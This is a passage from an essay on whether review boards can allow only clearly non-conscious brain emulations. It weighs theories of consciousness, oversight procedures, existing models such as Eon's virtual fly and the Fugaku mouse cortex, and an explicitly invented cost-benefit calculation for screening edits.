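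Both sides were partly right. The team used prefrontal activity in the patients with implants to judge whether they were seeing a face or an object, and was right about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With activity from the back of the cortex, it was right more than 95% of the time. But it found no prefrontal information about which face or object a person saw, and almost none about which way a face was turned, although people plainly experience both. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. At the back of the cortex, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the image was shown, as integrated information theory predicted, but the team did not find the lasting synchrony the theory also predicted. Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

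A board could lower its credence in both theories a little, but it should hesitate to do more. Ferrante and colleagues tested where in the brain each theory's supporters expect consciousness to arise because, as they point out, the mathematical or computational core of each theory is hard to test directly. A workspace theorist could drop the claim about the prefrontal cortex and keep the idea of a workspace. That core idea is what matters for a computer model, so the 0.6 for the mouse could stay the same even if the theory did badly in tests on human brains.

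*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) draws its main lesson about the measurements. Some higher-order theorists make the same prefrontal prediction as the workspace theorists, so if it fails, that counts against both groups and doesn't help to choose between them. The article also notes that workspace theorists have since published their own interpretation of the data. A board therefore can't assume that criteria agreed in advance will end an argument.

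*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Animal studies can record from single neurons, which the human study did not do. But even if researchers found which mouse circuits accompany experience, a board would still not know whether a simulation of those circuits has any.

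### Who decides which theories count

The board has many theories of consciousness to choose from. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review of 22 theories based in the biology of the brain and a broader 2024 count that found more than 200. If the board admitted all 200, it would probably never clear anything under the veto rule.

The board could borrow the test that Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest for moral principles, and consider any theory of consciousness that a substantial minority of experts or of the informed public supports. Schwitzgebel and Garza don't extend the test to theories of consciousness themselves, and although doing so is natural, it gives awkward results. Of the ten experts in Shiller and colleagues' survey who rated integrated information theory, four gave it 0 out of 10 and only one gave it 5 or more. A board relying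 on this survey might leave the theory out, but Ferrante and colleagues chose it for their experiment because it is so prominent in the scientific literature. Evidently a theory can be widely discussed even when most of the people discussing it find it implausible. The survey's thirteen respondents are also too few to establish what a substantial minority of the field believes.

A board might instead admit theories on their scientific merits, but this can also change the outcome. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, argue that no experiment could support either recurrent processing theory or integrated information theory. They reason that for any network with feedback loops, engineers could in principle build one without loops that gives practically the same output for every input. On both theories, only the network with loops could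 be conscious. But a person with either network in their head would press the same buttons and give the same reports, so no experiment could confirm this difference.

Other researchers have published replies to this argument. If the board accepted the argument and struck both theories from the list, the column would easily pass the veto rule. Its highest figure on any remaining theory would be 1%, and its average would fall to 0.7%.

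Since deleting one item from the list can clear a model, the laboratory should not control the list. It would be better for a standing outside panel to publish the list, with reasons, before any team submits a model. The panel should include supporters of rival theories, as the test of the two theories did, and people who reject them all.

The panel would also need to revise the list regularly. Schwitzgebel stresses that whether a system's personhood is debatable depends on the evidence available to a particular community and is not a fixed property of the system. A column that the panel clears this year could become a debatable case next year even if its code stays the same.

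Panpsychism is the hardest case for any such panel. Under the veto rule, admitting it would leave nothing clearly non-conscious. Averaging helps only somewhat, because a panpsychist gives the column a 100% chance of having some experience. A credence of only 1.5% in panpsychism would therefore push the column's average over 5%, and at a credence of 5% or more, nothing would be clearly non-conscious. The test of expert support doesn't obviously exclude panpsychism either, since Schwitzgebel and Garza include it among the live possibilities. Shiller and colleagues left it out of their first version but list it as a candidate for a later one.

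I think a panel can set aside most forms of panpsychism without declaring them false. If the electrons in the computer cluster have tiny experiences, they would also have them if the cluster were processing the university's payroll, so this gives no reason to stop the experiment. A panpsychist has a relevant objection only if running the model would combine those experiences into a single subject. The panel could consider a version of panpsychism once its supporters explain when experiences combine and what that implies for a given model.

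### The small network argument

Panpsychists say openly that consciousness is everywhere. Other theorists don't, but their criteria may include far more than they intend. In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) asked how few neurons could meet the conditions various theories set for consciousness.

Herzog and colleagues found that fewer than ten neurons are usually enough to meet a proposed criterion for consciousness. Two neurons connected to each other in both directions form a recurrent system, which some theorists have linked to consciousness. Three connected neurons can fire in synchrony, which other theorists have linked to it. Seven can form a network in which signals compete and the winner settles into a stable state, with three neurons competing, three supplying the input, and one adjusting how readily the network accepts a match. Herzog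 and colleagues also designed a nine-neuron network, made of three tight clusters with weak links between them, that scores highly on a measure of complexity proposed by Tononi, who later developed integrated information theory. Hardly anyone believes that these networks are conscious, so Herzog and colleagues conclude that the criteria may be necessary for consciousness but cannot be sufficient.

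Also requiring a large network doesn't help much. Herzog and colleagues describe a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its immediate neighbours, and see no reason to think it more likely to be conscious than a chain of three. Requiring intelligence doesn't help much either, since a basic calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2, presumably without experiencing anything.

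A theorist could also accept that tiny networks have a faint consciousness, but this brings back the problem of combination. If someone connects two conscious three-neuron networks, there might be one subject, still two, or several new ones. Doerig and colleagues add that if fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain may contain billions of conscious parts, and the theorist has to explain why a person seems to be only one of them.

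Doerig and colleagues compared thirteen theories of consciousness and found that several face a dilemma. If a theorist describes the crucial mechanism in simple computational terms, a tiny network can have it. If the theorist ties the mechanism to the complex processes of a human brain, a board that wants to classify brain models can't use the theory to determine which other systems are conscious.

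This casts doubt on the laboratory's 15% figure in the invented example. The column contains many loops like the two-neuron one. If one such loop is enough for consciousness, the figure should be close to 100%, as it should for a two-neuron exercise in an undergraduate course. If the theory requires much more, such as the organised loops of a whole visual system, the figure might be close to zero. The 15% is best understood as a guess about which version of the theory is right.

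The panel could reduce the guesswork by asking a theory's supporters what the smallest conscious network would be. If they say the two-neuron loop is conscious, the panel has reason to treat them like panpsychists and ask what makes a larger model a subject. If they deny it, they have to explain what the loop lacks, and the panel can check whether the column has it. Some supporters will say they don't know, which is a reason to keep the column in the middle category for now.

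### Disagreement about which cases are uncertain

McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, argues that the policy fails even before anyone chooses a rule, because people disagree about which systems are disputed. The policy is attractive because developers don't have to work out whether a disputed system is conscious, but they do have to recognise that it is disputed in order to avoid building it. Some people are confident that current language models are not conscious, while others think the question is open. As McClelland puts it, "we cannot even agree on how uncertain we are". He concludes that the policy in its original form is untenable, and proposes drawing the line at states that would feel good or bad if they were conscious.

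On their ratings, the thirteen experts would disagree about whether the column is clear, with eleven saying that it is and two not. The board could count this split as a dispute and keep the column in the middle. But then it would have to decide how many dissenters make a dispute, and people will disagree about that too.

One reply is that the board doesn't need to know exactly where the middle begins if it approves only models that are far from it. It could require a figure below 1% on every admitted theory, and refuse the column even though most experts would approve it. McClelland has a related worry about precautionary rules that apply above some probability of sentience. He argues that any estimate will have a large margin of error, so nobody can be confident which side of the threshold a system is on. He notes that Birch gives no number and refers instead to a chance that it would be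 "irresponsible to ignore".

A strict limit resolves this worry for some models, because even if an estimate is badly wrong, the true probability of consciousness can still be well below 5%. Models near the new limit could still be wrongly cleared, but those mistakes matter less, since a model wrongly cleared at 2% is still unlikely to be conscious. The drawback is that the board will refuse many models that almost certainly feel nothing.

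Another reply is to agree on a procedure. People who disagree about the column might still accept the decision of a panel that fixed its list, its limit and its way of collecting estimates before it saw the model. The test of the two theories shows the value and limits of this approach. Rivals agreed on common pass and fail criteria, which they had not managed before, but they still disagreed about what the results meant.

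A procedure can settle what a laboratory may do in the meantime, but it cannot make a model's status clear to someone who rejects the panel's list. A board that relies on such a procedure should say that the model is "cleared under the panel's rules", not that it is known to feel nothing. I don't think this defeats the policy, since review boards often have to decide before the science is settled. But it does weaken the original promise that laboratories would avoid the dispute altogether.

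The most promising reply is to start from cases that almost nobody disputes. The small network argument works only because readers find it absurd that two or nine neurons could be conscious, so the board can use tiny networks as reference cases. ELIZA can be another, since it scored no higher than 3% on any of the thirteen stances. The panel could then check whether a new model has any feature that the reference cases lack and that any admitted theory treats as evidence of consciousness. This method uses comparisons, which Shiller and colleagues trust more than their absolute figures. It also makes disagreements easier to locate, because an objector has to name a feature, such as a workspace or a model of the self, that the laboratory can look for.

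This approach won't satisfy theorists who accept a trace of consciousness in very small networks. The comparisons also become less secure as the models grow. A network of twenty neurons is very like one of nine, and a network of forty is very like one of twenty, so a panel that kept reasoning this way would eventually clear a whole mouse brain. To prevent this, the panel should compare each new model with the original reference cases, not with the last model it approved. It should stop clearing models at the point where experts no longer agree, which is probably somewhere between the two-neuron loop and the cortical column.

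## Sorting brain models before and during an experiment

A panel can compare a new model with its reference cases only if the laboratory has described the model in enough detail. Announcements of brain models usually lead with the number of neurons, but this helps little because none of the main theories of consciousness sets a minimum. Schwitzgebel and Garza never turned their policy into steps for a laboratory, so the procedure outlined here is inferred. The team writes a record of the model, and the panel judges the model under each admitted theory. The board then classifies the model, lists the changes that would reopen the question, and decides in advance what happens if a running model changes class.

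### The record

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, web version) lists the requirements for a minimal brain emulation, and this list would make a good first page for the record. The model must cover roughly all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of its synapses, include different cell types, represent each neuron as at least a single point, and run at the timescale of spikes.

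These conditions measure how faithful a model is to a brain, and a model could fail several of them and still be conscious. The rest of the record should therefore cover the features that the admitted theories treat as relevant to consciousness. A global workspace theorist would need to know which regions the model includes and whether long-range connections let signals from one region reach all the others. A recurrent processing theorist would mainly need to know about the feedback wiring, and a higher-order theorist would mainly need to know about any part of the model that tracks the model's own states. A supporter of integrated information theory would ask about the hardware first. Someone with a biological view would ask whether the model has a body and does anything to maintain it.

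The team should also enter the planned running time, speed, number of copies, and whether connections can change during a run. A model that learns may have a feature in its third week that it lacked on its first day. For every entry, the team should say whether it measured the value in the brain it is copying, took it from data on other animals, or guessed.

Some entries will stay blank until somebody runs the model. A board can classify the design first, then approve a run of a few seconds to fill in the blanks, and only then consider the full experiment.

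### Verdicts, triggers and a plan for stopping

The panel gives an estimate for each admitted theory and notes which entries in the record the estimate depends on. If the record doesn't contain enough information for an estimate, the model stays uncleared on that theory. The board then applies its decision rule.

The approval should specify which changes will reopen the review. These include adding a region, turning on learning, connecting a body, running the model for much longer than planned, and moving it to different hardware. They also include the enhancement the team wants to test, since it changes the model too, and any revision of the panel's list of theories.

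Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe how an operator could replace all the neurons of one type with a more or less detailed variant while the emulation is running, one brain region at a time, as demand changes. This would complicate sorting, because a board that had approved "the model" would have approved many models. The board would do better to approve a range of settings and classify the combination most likely to be conscious, which will usually be the most detailed one.

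A model could change class during a run if the panel revises its list or if the team observes something missing from the record, such as activity spreading from one region to all the others. The team should list such signs beforehand and, where possible, have the software pause the run when one appears.

Pausing a digital model is fairly safe. Linssen and Koene explain that a simulation advances in discrete steps and its state is usually well defined only between them. If the software stops between two steps and saves every variable, including those of the virtual body, no time passes for the model and nothing is lost. Analogue brain-like chips may not allow this, because electrical noise and differences between components affect what they compute. Before approving the first long run, a board should therefore ask the team to demonstrate that it can save and restore the model.

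The laboratory should be able to pause a model at any time, but it should not decide alone whether to resume or delete it, because it has a stake in the answer. The board could make both decisions and name a custodian for the saved state in case the laboratory closes. Cost is a weak reason to delete a mouse model, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A human model needs about a thousand times as much. The custodian would also have to keep the file secure. Linssen and Koene imagine a blackmailer who breaks into the host computer and tortures an emulation until someone pays a ransom.

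### Four real models

Four existing simulations show how much the record can add to a neuron count. The biophysicist Rodney Cotterill built CyberChild, a simulated infant, as a test bed for studying consciousness. Spaun, from the University of Waterloo, performs simple mental tasks such as recognising digits and recalling lists, and draws its answers with a simulated arm. An American and Japanese team simulated a mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer (Dueweke, 2025). The newest is a virtual fruit fly from the company Eon Systems.

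| Model | Size | What it covers | Body | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberChild | About 21 neurons per region | Many brain regions | Simulated infant with bodily needs | A handful of neurons stands in for each region |
| Spaun | 2.5 million neurons | Vision, memory and action for a set of tasks | Little more than an eye and an arm | Very simple neurons |
| Fugaku mouse cortex, 2025 | Almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses | 86 regions of the cortex | None | Leaves out the rest of the brain; shown only at rest |
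| Eon's fly, March 2026 | Over 125,000 neurons, about 50 million synapses | The central brain | Virtual fly with 87 joints | Learning and hormones largely missing |

No panel has ruled on any of these models, so any verdict on them is a guess. The mouse cortex model is the largest and most detailed. It divides each neuron into many compartments and tracks the flow of ions through them, and it has about a seventh as many neurons as a mouse's brain. It also has far more feedback loops than the cortical column in the invented example, so a board that refused the column because of its loops would have to refuse the cortex too. The cortex was simulated at rest, with no task, but that does not make it clearly non-conscious, since people dream with very little outside input.

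The veto rule might therefore have stopped an experiment that researchers have already run and hardly anyone found troubling. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to think 15% was too high for the column, or to prefer averaging. A supporter of the veto rule could reply that the lack of concern proves little if nobody asked the question.

Even with fifty regions, CyberChild would have only about a thousand neurons, so by size it is close to the tiny networks the panel uses as reference cases. But it also has a stomach, a bladder, pain receptors and a blood-sugar level that falls unless a human operator feeds it. Sandberg has said that he worries about CyberChild, and that its many connected regions make it in a sense more meaningful as an organism than Spaun, which has thousands of times as many neurons. A panel might still clear CyberChild, but it would have to explain why a simulated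 need for food in a brain-like network is not a reason for doubt.

Very large neuron counts can be just as misleading. Eugene Izhikevich once simulated 100 billion neurons, more than a human brain has, with a quadrillion synapses. The connections were random, and the program regenerated them whenever it needed them instead of storing them, so the network's activity could not change its wiring lastingly. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes the limits of the human-scale model that researchers at Fudan University built, which ran at 1/120 of real speed. The researchers inferred its wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. A record that marked each entry as measured or guessed would list nearly all of this model's wiring as guessed.

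### The fly that was or was not uploaded

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is the company's own account of how its virtual fly works. The company counts about 140,000 neurons, while press reports gave a figure of over 125,000. The system repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model computes a response from the wiring map of a real fly. A few output neurons then set simple commands, such as "turn" or "groom", and the body's movement changes what the fly senses next. In Eon's video, the fly follows a taste to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats.

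Eon acknowledges several limits in its model fly. The visual system is somewhat "decorative", because its activity hardly affects behaviour. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but the model uses only a handful. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly these neurons affect the body, and separate controllers trained to imitate real flies produce the walking. The model also has almost nothing corresponding to hunger, arousal or mating state, all of which change how a living fly responds to the same taste.

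Eon's chief executive nevertheless appeared to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the pre-programmed body hides the brain model's errors. The body already knows how to walk and groom, so a random number generator, or a model of another animal's brain, could produce similar behaviour. The virtual world also presents one task at a time, so there may only ever be one sensible thing to do. The glowing neurons in the video come from the visual model, but a separate model switches the behaviours on and off. The foundation argues that a true emulation has to match the fly's internal activity, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

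Eon concedes most of these facts, and the foundation has the better case about the word "upload". A review board could test the foundation's objection by asking the team to replace the brain model with random noise and run the body again. If the fly still walks to the food and grooms, the board can learn almost nothing about the brain model from that behaviour and should not count it as evidence of consciousness.

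But a failed upload may not be clearly non-conscious. The foundation judges a model by whether it reproduces a fly, and a model that does this badly might still have experiences, perhaps unlike any fly's. The panel would have to consider the loops and sensory pathways the model does have, and it would have no firm starting point, because scientists disagree about whether living flies feel anything.

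### What has followed since March 2026

Eon said it would emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* described the company as still collecting data in March 2026, and by early December Eon had not announced a finished mouse emulation.

The schedule looks very optimistic. According to Schons, a programme at the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Unless Eon maps the rest itself, a mouse model from that year would rely on guessed wiring. Schons expects accurate emulations of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years. If those succeed, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, though he allows for ten times the cost and ten more years. He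 expects a human emulation in the late 2040s, give or take 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute gave the same range for flies and fish in May 2026, but it took the figures from the report that Schons led, so its estimate is not independent support.

Fly models have advanced faster. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced in *A connectomics milestone* a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The nerve cord, which corresponds roughly to a spinal cord, carries the brain's commands to the body. With this map, modellers could begin to replace pre-trained walking controllers with the fly's own circuits. That would partly answer Carboncopies' objection, and such an upgrade should reopen a review.

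Hobbyists began using the new wiring map before any review board had considered it. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, recounts that within days people had connected fly models to the video games Doom and Minecraft and to a robot. One Reddit user worried that they were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault, a neuroscientist, replies that virtual fly brains are not conscious and that most of the demonstrations do not run a complete loop from sensation to movement. The model that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber had largely memorised one song. This is good evidence that the wiring map contributes little to the behaviour viewers see. It is weaker evidence about consciousness, because some theories require only feedback loops inside the brain, and those are present whether or not the model receives the music as input.

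These projects also show that a laboratory's review board has little control over who runs a brain model. Schons estimates that a simple fly model runs on a gaming computer, and that the simplest possible mouse model would need only about 20 graphics processors. Once somebody publishes a mouse model, small companies and determined amateurs could run it. The people who release the files may be the last ones a board can influence, so publication should be on the list of events that trigger a review.

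In November, Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected over five years from roughly 100 people. Like the language model trained on a diary, the simulation would have no synapses for the laboratory to edit, so a board would have to classify it like any other AI system.

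### What fidelity tests can add

A record consists mostly of the team's own description of its model. Linssen and Koene propose tests at two levels that could check this description.

Network tests compare the model's electrical activity with a real brain's. They measure how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, how closely groups of neurons synchronise, and how complex the network's response to a stimulus is. Behavioural tests compare the copy's performance with the original person's. The N-back task, in which the subject sees a series of letters and responds when the current letter matches the one N places earlier, suits the memory experiment. Other tasks test planning, attention, language or specific personal memories. The aim is a close match rather than a high score, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should also have trouble reading.

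The network tests could change a panel's verdict. If the time step is too long, simulated neurons fire together when real ones would not. A theorist who links consciousness to synchrony might then overestimate the model's chance of being conscious. Rerunning the model with a shorter step would reveal the error, because the false synchrony would fade. Errors in the wiring map could also mislead the team. Linssen and Koene suggest that missing synapses could erase memories, so a copy might do badly on a memory test because of a faulty scan rather than the team's edit.

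The Carboncopies Foundation, where Linssen and Koene work, says nobody has yet validated a working model of any brain, even one with only a few hundred neurons. It is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge to provide the common benchmarks the field lacks. Linssen and Koene say that judging fidelity requires a comprehensive set of tests, but that even these would not be enough.

A panel can learn even less about experience from the tests. Linssen and Koene take it as an axiom that whole-brain emulation will work, and they write that a sufficiently detailed simulated brain would experience sensations. They do not argue for this, and say the debate is outside their paper's scope. Someone who holds the substrate view could accept a perfect score on every test and still deny that the copy feels anything. But for people who think the right causal organisation is enough for consciousness, a high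 score is strong evidence of it, because it shows that the copy shares the organisation of a conscious being's brain.

A low score should not reassure anyone, because a bad copy might be worse off than a good one. Linssen and Koene warn that low-fidelity emulations could be prone to mental disorders, including some that do not occur in nature. The behavioural tests also require the team to run the copy for minutes or hours, and to make it complete enough to understand instructions. A copy that can take an N-back test is well past the point where experts agree that it feels nothing, so the board should classify it before testing.

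### How a review can go wrong

A laboratory could get the answer it wants by influencing which theories are chosen. An outside panel makes this harder, but outsiders are scarce. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and they disclose in their report that one of its five authors, Philip Shiu, owns shares in Eon. Such disclosure is good practice, and the board will need a lot of it in so small a field. Biased selection would leave evidence, such as the panel dropping a theory soon after receiving a project that the theory would block, or using different lists of theories for similar models. The board can check for bias by restoring each excluded theory and seeing whether the classification changes. If it does, the panel should publish its reasons for excluding that theory.

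Drift through small upgrades is harder to catch because no one has to intend it. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the mouse cortex, says the field is moving from single brain areas to the whole mouse brain, and eventually hopes to model human brains. Each step in such a programme can look like routine progress. Linssen and Koene add that changes with slight effects on their own may have large effects together. A long change log with a single old approval is a sign of unnoticed drift. As with the reference cases, the board should compare each version with the first one it approved rather than the most recent one. A full review at fixed intervals would also catch the drift, even if no one has reported a change.

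An edit can also change a model's class by working as intended. If a laboratory improves attention by strengthening the long-range connections between the front and back of the brain, information in the copy may become more widely available, which is what workspace theorists look for. An edit that helps the copy notice its own mistakes could also give it something like the self-representation that higher-order theorists require. The edited copy might then no longer be clearly non-conscious, even though the unedited one is. This may be common, because many enhancements target abilities that feature in theories of consciousness. The team would miss the change if it compared only the two copies' test scores, so it also needs to compare them on the features that the panel used, starting with a very short run of the edited copy.

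Sandberg describes the habit of assuming that a simulation cannot matter because it is only a simulation, which could defeat all of these safeguards. He thinks modellers are prone to it because they built the system and so feel they understand it, although they have to run it to find out what it does. The assumption is also convenient. A model that might matter brings extra work and arguments at meetings, so once people have decided that a model does not matter, they have a motive not to reconsider. In a board's paperwork, the habit would show up as verdicts without reasons, identical wording for very different models, and years without any reclassification. Requiring a written reason under each theory would help, as would asking one member to argue the other side.

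### Committees that already exist

A board for brain models could adopt nearly all of the following procedures from animal research. In the United States, an institutional animal care and use committee includes a veterinarian and at least one person with no other connection to the institution. It reviews experiments before they begin and significant changes before researchers make them, and it can suspend a study. European law also requires grading each project's expected severity in advance and reviewing severe projects afterwards.

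However, these committees take for granted that a mouse can suffer and consider how to reduce the suffering, so they would need the panel's help with a model whose consciousness is in doubt. They also generally don't review research on insects. A laboratory can experiment on living fruit flies without asking any such committee, and its staff would reasonably object if simulating a fly required more paperwork.

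Reviewing brain models in tiers, as is done for stem-cell research, could keep the burden of oversight proportionate. The International Society for Stem Cell Research sorts experiments into those that need no special review, those that researchers must report or submit to a specialist committee, and those that nobody should do. Fly emulations might need only a public record, while a detailed mouse or human model would go to the full board.

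In its 2021 guidelines, the society found no evidence that brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, were conscious or felt pain, so it did not ask for specialist review. It told researchers to watch for new concerns as organoids became more complex, but did not say how complex an organoid would have to be for a committee to reconsider. A board for brain models could use the same review tiers, but it would need to write down which entries in the record move a model from one tier to the next.

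## What research is lost if only clearly non-conscious models are allowed

A board that reviews brain models in tiers can approve small ones quickly. If it follows the excluded middle policy strictly, it will approve little else. How much research the laboratory loses depends on what it wants to know about an edit. The table lists some common questions, the smallest model that could plausibly answer each, and a guess at how a board using the veto rule would class that model.

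| Question about an edit | Smallest useful model | Probable class |
|---|---|---|
| Does it strengthen a synapse? | One synapse | Clearly non-conscious |
| Does it make a neuron fire too readily? | One neuron | Clearly non-conscious |
| Does it help a network store new memories without losing old ones? | A few hundred simple units | Clearly non-conscious, unless the panel counts every feedback loop |
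| Does it push a network towards seizures? | A small circuit, or a coarse network of regions | Clearly non-conscious if small enough |
| Does it improve attention? | Several regions with long-range connections | Probably the middle |
| Does it change mood or motivation? | Emotion and reward circuits, neuromodulators, perhaps a body | Middle |
| Does it change personality? | Most of a brain, learning for weeks | Middle |
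| Does it have side effects nobody expected? | A whole brain | Middle |

### Questions for small models

Researchers have modelled single cells for decades. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley wrote equations for the currents through the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre. They calculated that an impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. In 1997, Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram published a model of a single synapse that reproduces how its signal weakens when the neuron fires in quick succession. With models like these, a team could check whether an edit to an ion channel makes a cell too excitable. Changes that last for days are harder to predict, because researchers have fitted most models of lasting synaptic change to artificial patterns of stimulation and don't know how well they carry over to natural activity. Relaxing the policy would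 not supply the missing data.

Small networks can also help researchers study memory. John Hopfield showed in 1982 that a network of simple connected units can recall a number of stored patterns equal to about 15% of its units before errors become severe, so 1,000 units hold about 150 memories. The team could use a model of this kind to check whether its hippocampal edit makes new memories stick at the expense of old ones. Hopfield's network consists almost entirely of feedback loops, but students build such networks as exercises, and a panel would call one disputed only under a theory that attributes consciousness unusually readily.

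A circuit's wiring alone is sometimes enough to predict some of its behavior. Mineault describes a fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Every neuron in it has the same threshold and time constant. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, which the team found by trial and error. This crude model still produces simple feeding responses when researchers stimulate its sugar-sensing neurons. Mineault lists what a wiring map leaves out, including how much current each synapse passes and how long it takes. He adds that wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does, while learning matters much more in the mammalian cortex. Success with a fly's feeding circuit is therefore only weak evidence that a wiring-based model could predict the effects of a memory edit in people.

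Seizures are a less clear case. The Allen Institute suggests using the mouse cortex model that ran on the Fugaku supercomputer to study how seizures spread and how brain waves shape focus. Its Japanese partner, the University of Electro-Communications (2025), also suggests studying Alzheimer's disease. These proposed uses have no results yet, and a strict board might refuse the model. A much coarser model may be enough for a first check. Viktor Jirsa and colleagues in Marseille represent each region of an epilepsy patient's brain with a few equations, to help surgeons work out where the seizures start. If an edit caused runaway firing in a model like that, the team would have good reason to drop the edit. If it did not, the edit might still be dangerous, because the instability could depend on cell types that the model leaves out.

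### Questions that need more of the brain

In 1999, doctors in Paris reported on a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no psychiatric history, who had electrodes implanted to treat her movement problems. When the doctors switched on one contact, she began to cry and said she no longer wanted to live. The feeling passed within 90 seconds after they switched it off. That contact lay about two millimetres below the one that relieved her symptoms.

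A model of the movement circuit alone could not have predicted this. The model would also have needed the circuits involved in emotion, connected as they are in a brain, and probably the chemical signals that adjust them. Several theories of consciousness treat such features as evidence of experience, so the parts that make a model informative in a mood test also tend to make it unclear whether the model is conscious.

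McClelland proposes that developers avoid only states that would feel good or bad if they were conscious. He accepts that this might deprive people of some useful AI, but leaves it to critics to show that progress requires such states. That may be difficult to show for AI in general, but it is easy for a mood test, because researchers can't use a model with nothing resembling low mood to find out whether an edit causes low mood. His version of the policy might therefore preserve a good deal of research on vision or attention, but it would preserve almost none on mood.

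Motivation raises the same problem. Some people who take dopamine-like drugs for Parkinson's disease start to gamble compulsively, and a team could hardly detect that in a model with no circuits for reward or choice. To look for personality changes, the team would also need a copy that can learn and would have to run it for weeks. At the speed of the human-scale model that ran at 1/120 of real time, simulating one month would take almost ten years, so for now a lack of computing power rules out this research more firmly than any ethical policy.

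Unexpected side effects are the hardest to find with small models, because researchers don't know which parts of the brain to include. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedative, reduce anxiety but also impair memory formation, and someone who modelled only the anxiety circuits would miss the effect on memory. A laboratory could test the edit in a dozen small models of different regions, each clearly non-conscious. It would find side effects that arise within a region but miss those that depend on how regions interact.

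### An invented screening calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate edits, 100 of them harmful. Circuit models catch 60 of the harmful ones. A whole-brain mouse model would catch 30 of the remaining 40, so if the board bans it, 30 more harmful edits go on to the next stage of testing.

But using the mouse model could harm conscious subjects. The team doesn't yet know which edits are harmful, so it has to run all 40 harmful ones on the model. If the model has a 36% chance of being conscious, as in the earlier invented example, running each harmful edit once exposes an expected 40 × 0.36 = 14.4 conscious subjects to harm.

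Let w be the moral weight of one harm at the next stage compared with one harm to a conscious copy, and suppose that each harmful edit harms one subject there. The two policies then cause equal expected harm when the number of runs per edit is

r = 30w / (40 × 0.36).

With equal weights, r is about 2. If a harm at the next stage counts 20 times as much, perhaps because the next subject is a person, r is about 42. The mouse model reduces total expected harm below those numbers and adds to it above them. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

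| Assumption | Runs per edit at which the two policies balance |
|---|---|
| Equal moral weight | 2.1 |
| Harm at the next stage counts 20 times as much | 42 |
| Next stage uses ten living mice per edit, at equal weight | 21 |
| Mouse model catches only 10 of the 40, at equal weight | 0.7 |
| Chance of consciousness is 11%, at equal weight | 6.8 |
| Chance of consciousness is 49%, at equal weight | 1.5 |

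The last two rows use the lowest and highest results from the thirteen experts' ratings. If the model catches only 10 harmful edits, even one run per edit does more expected harm than good. This matters because the first mouse models will probably be poor. A better model would catch more harmful edits but might also be more likely to be conscious, so the team can't assume that improving the model will make the expected good outweigh the harm.

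Two runs are too few for a reliable test, given how much copies of the same brain can diverge by chance. But the team can abandon an edit as soon as one copy has a seizure, and do many runs only for edits that look safe. Harmful edits would then take fewer runs than average, which makes the mouse model look better.

The calculation also leaves out possible harms to the subjects given harmless edits. The team would run all 940 edits that pass the circuit models, because it can't tell the 900 harmless ones from the harmful ones. Running each edit once creates an expected 338 conscious subjects, even without unedited copies for comparison. If being confined in a bare virtual cage or deleted afterwards is itself a harm, such harms could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

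### Why a defender of the policy may reject the sum

Some defenders of the policy will object to adding up harms at all. On rights-based views, a laboratory may not make one person miserable to spare two others. This is a serious objection to using a human copy, but it is harder to make for a mouse copy. Animal-research committees already let scientists hurt some mice to help people, and someone who accepts that practice can't reject adding up harms merely because it weighs one subject's suffering against another's benefit.

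The expected figure of 14.4 is also not a possible outcome. The copies all have the same design and run on the same hardware, so presumably either all of them are conscious or none is. The laboratory therefore faces a 36% chance of harming 40 subjects, or 1,680 at 42 runs per edit, and a 64% chance of harming nobody. Schwitzgebel's complaint about weighting rights by credence applies here too, because nobody thinks that a copy has 36% of a mouse's interests. A board that cares more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average could reasonably set a much lower limit than 42.

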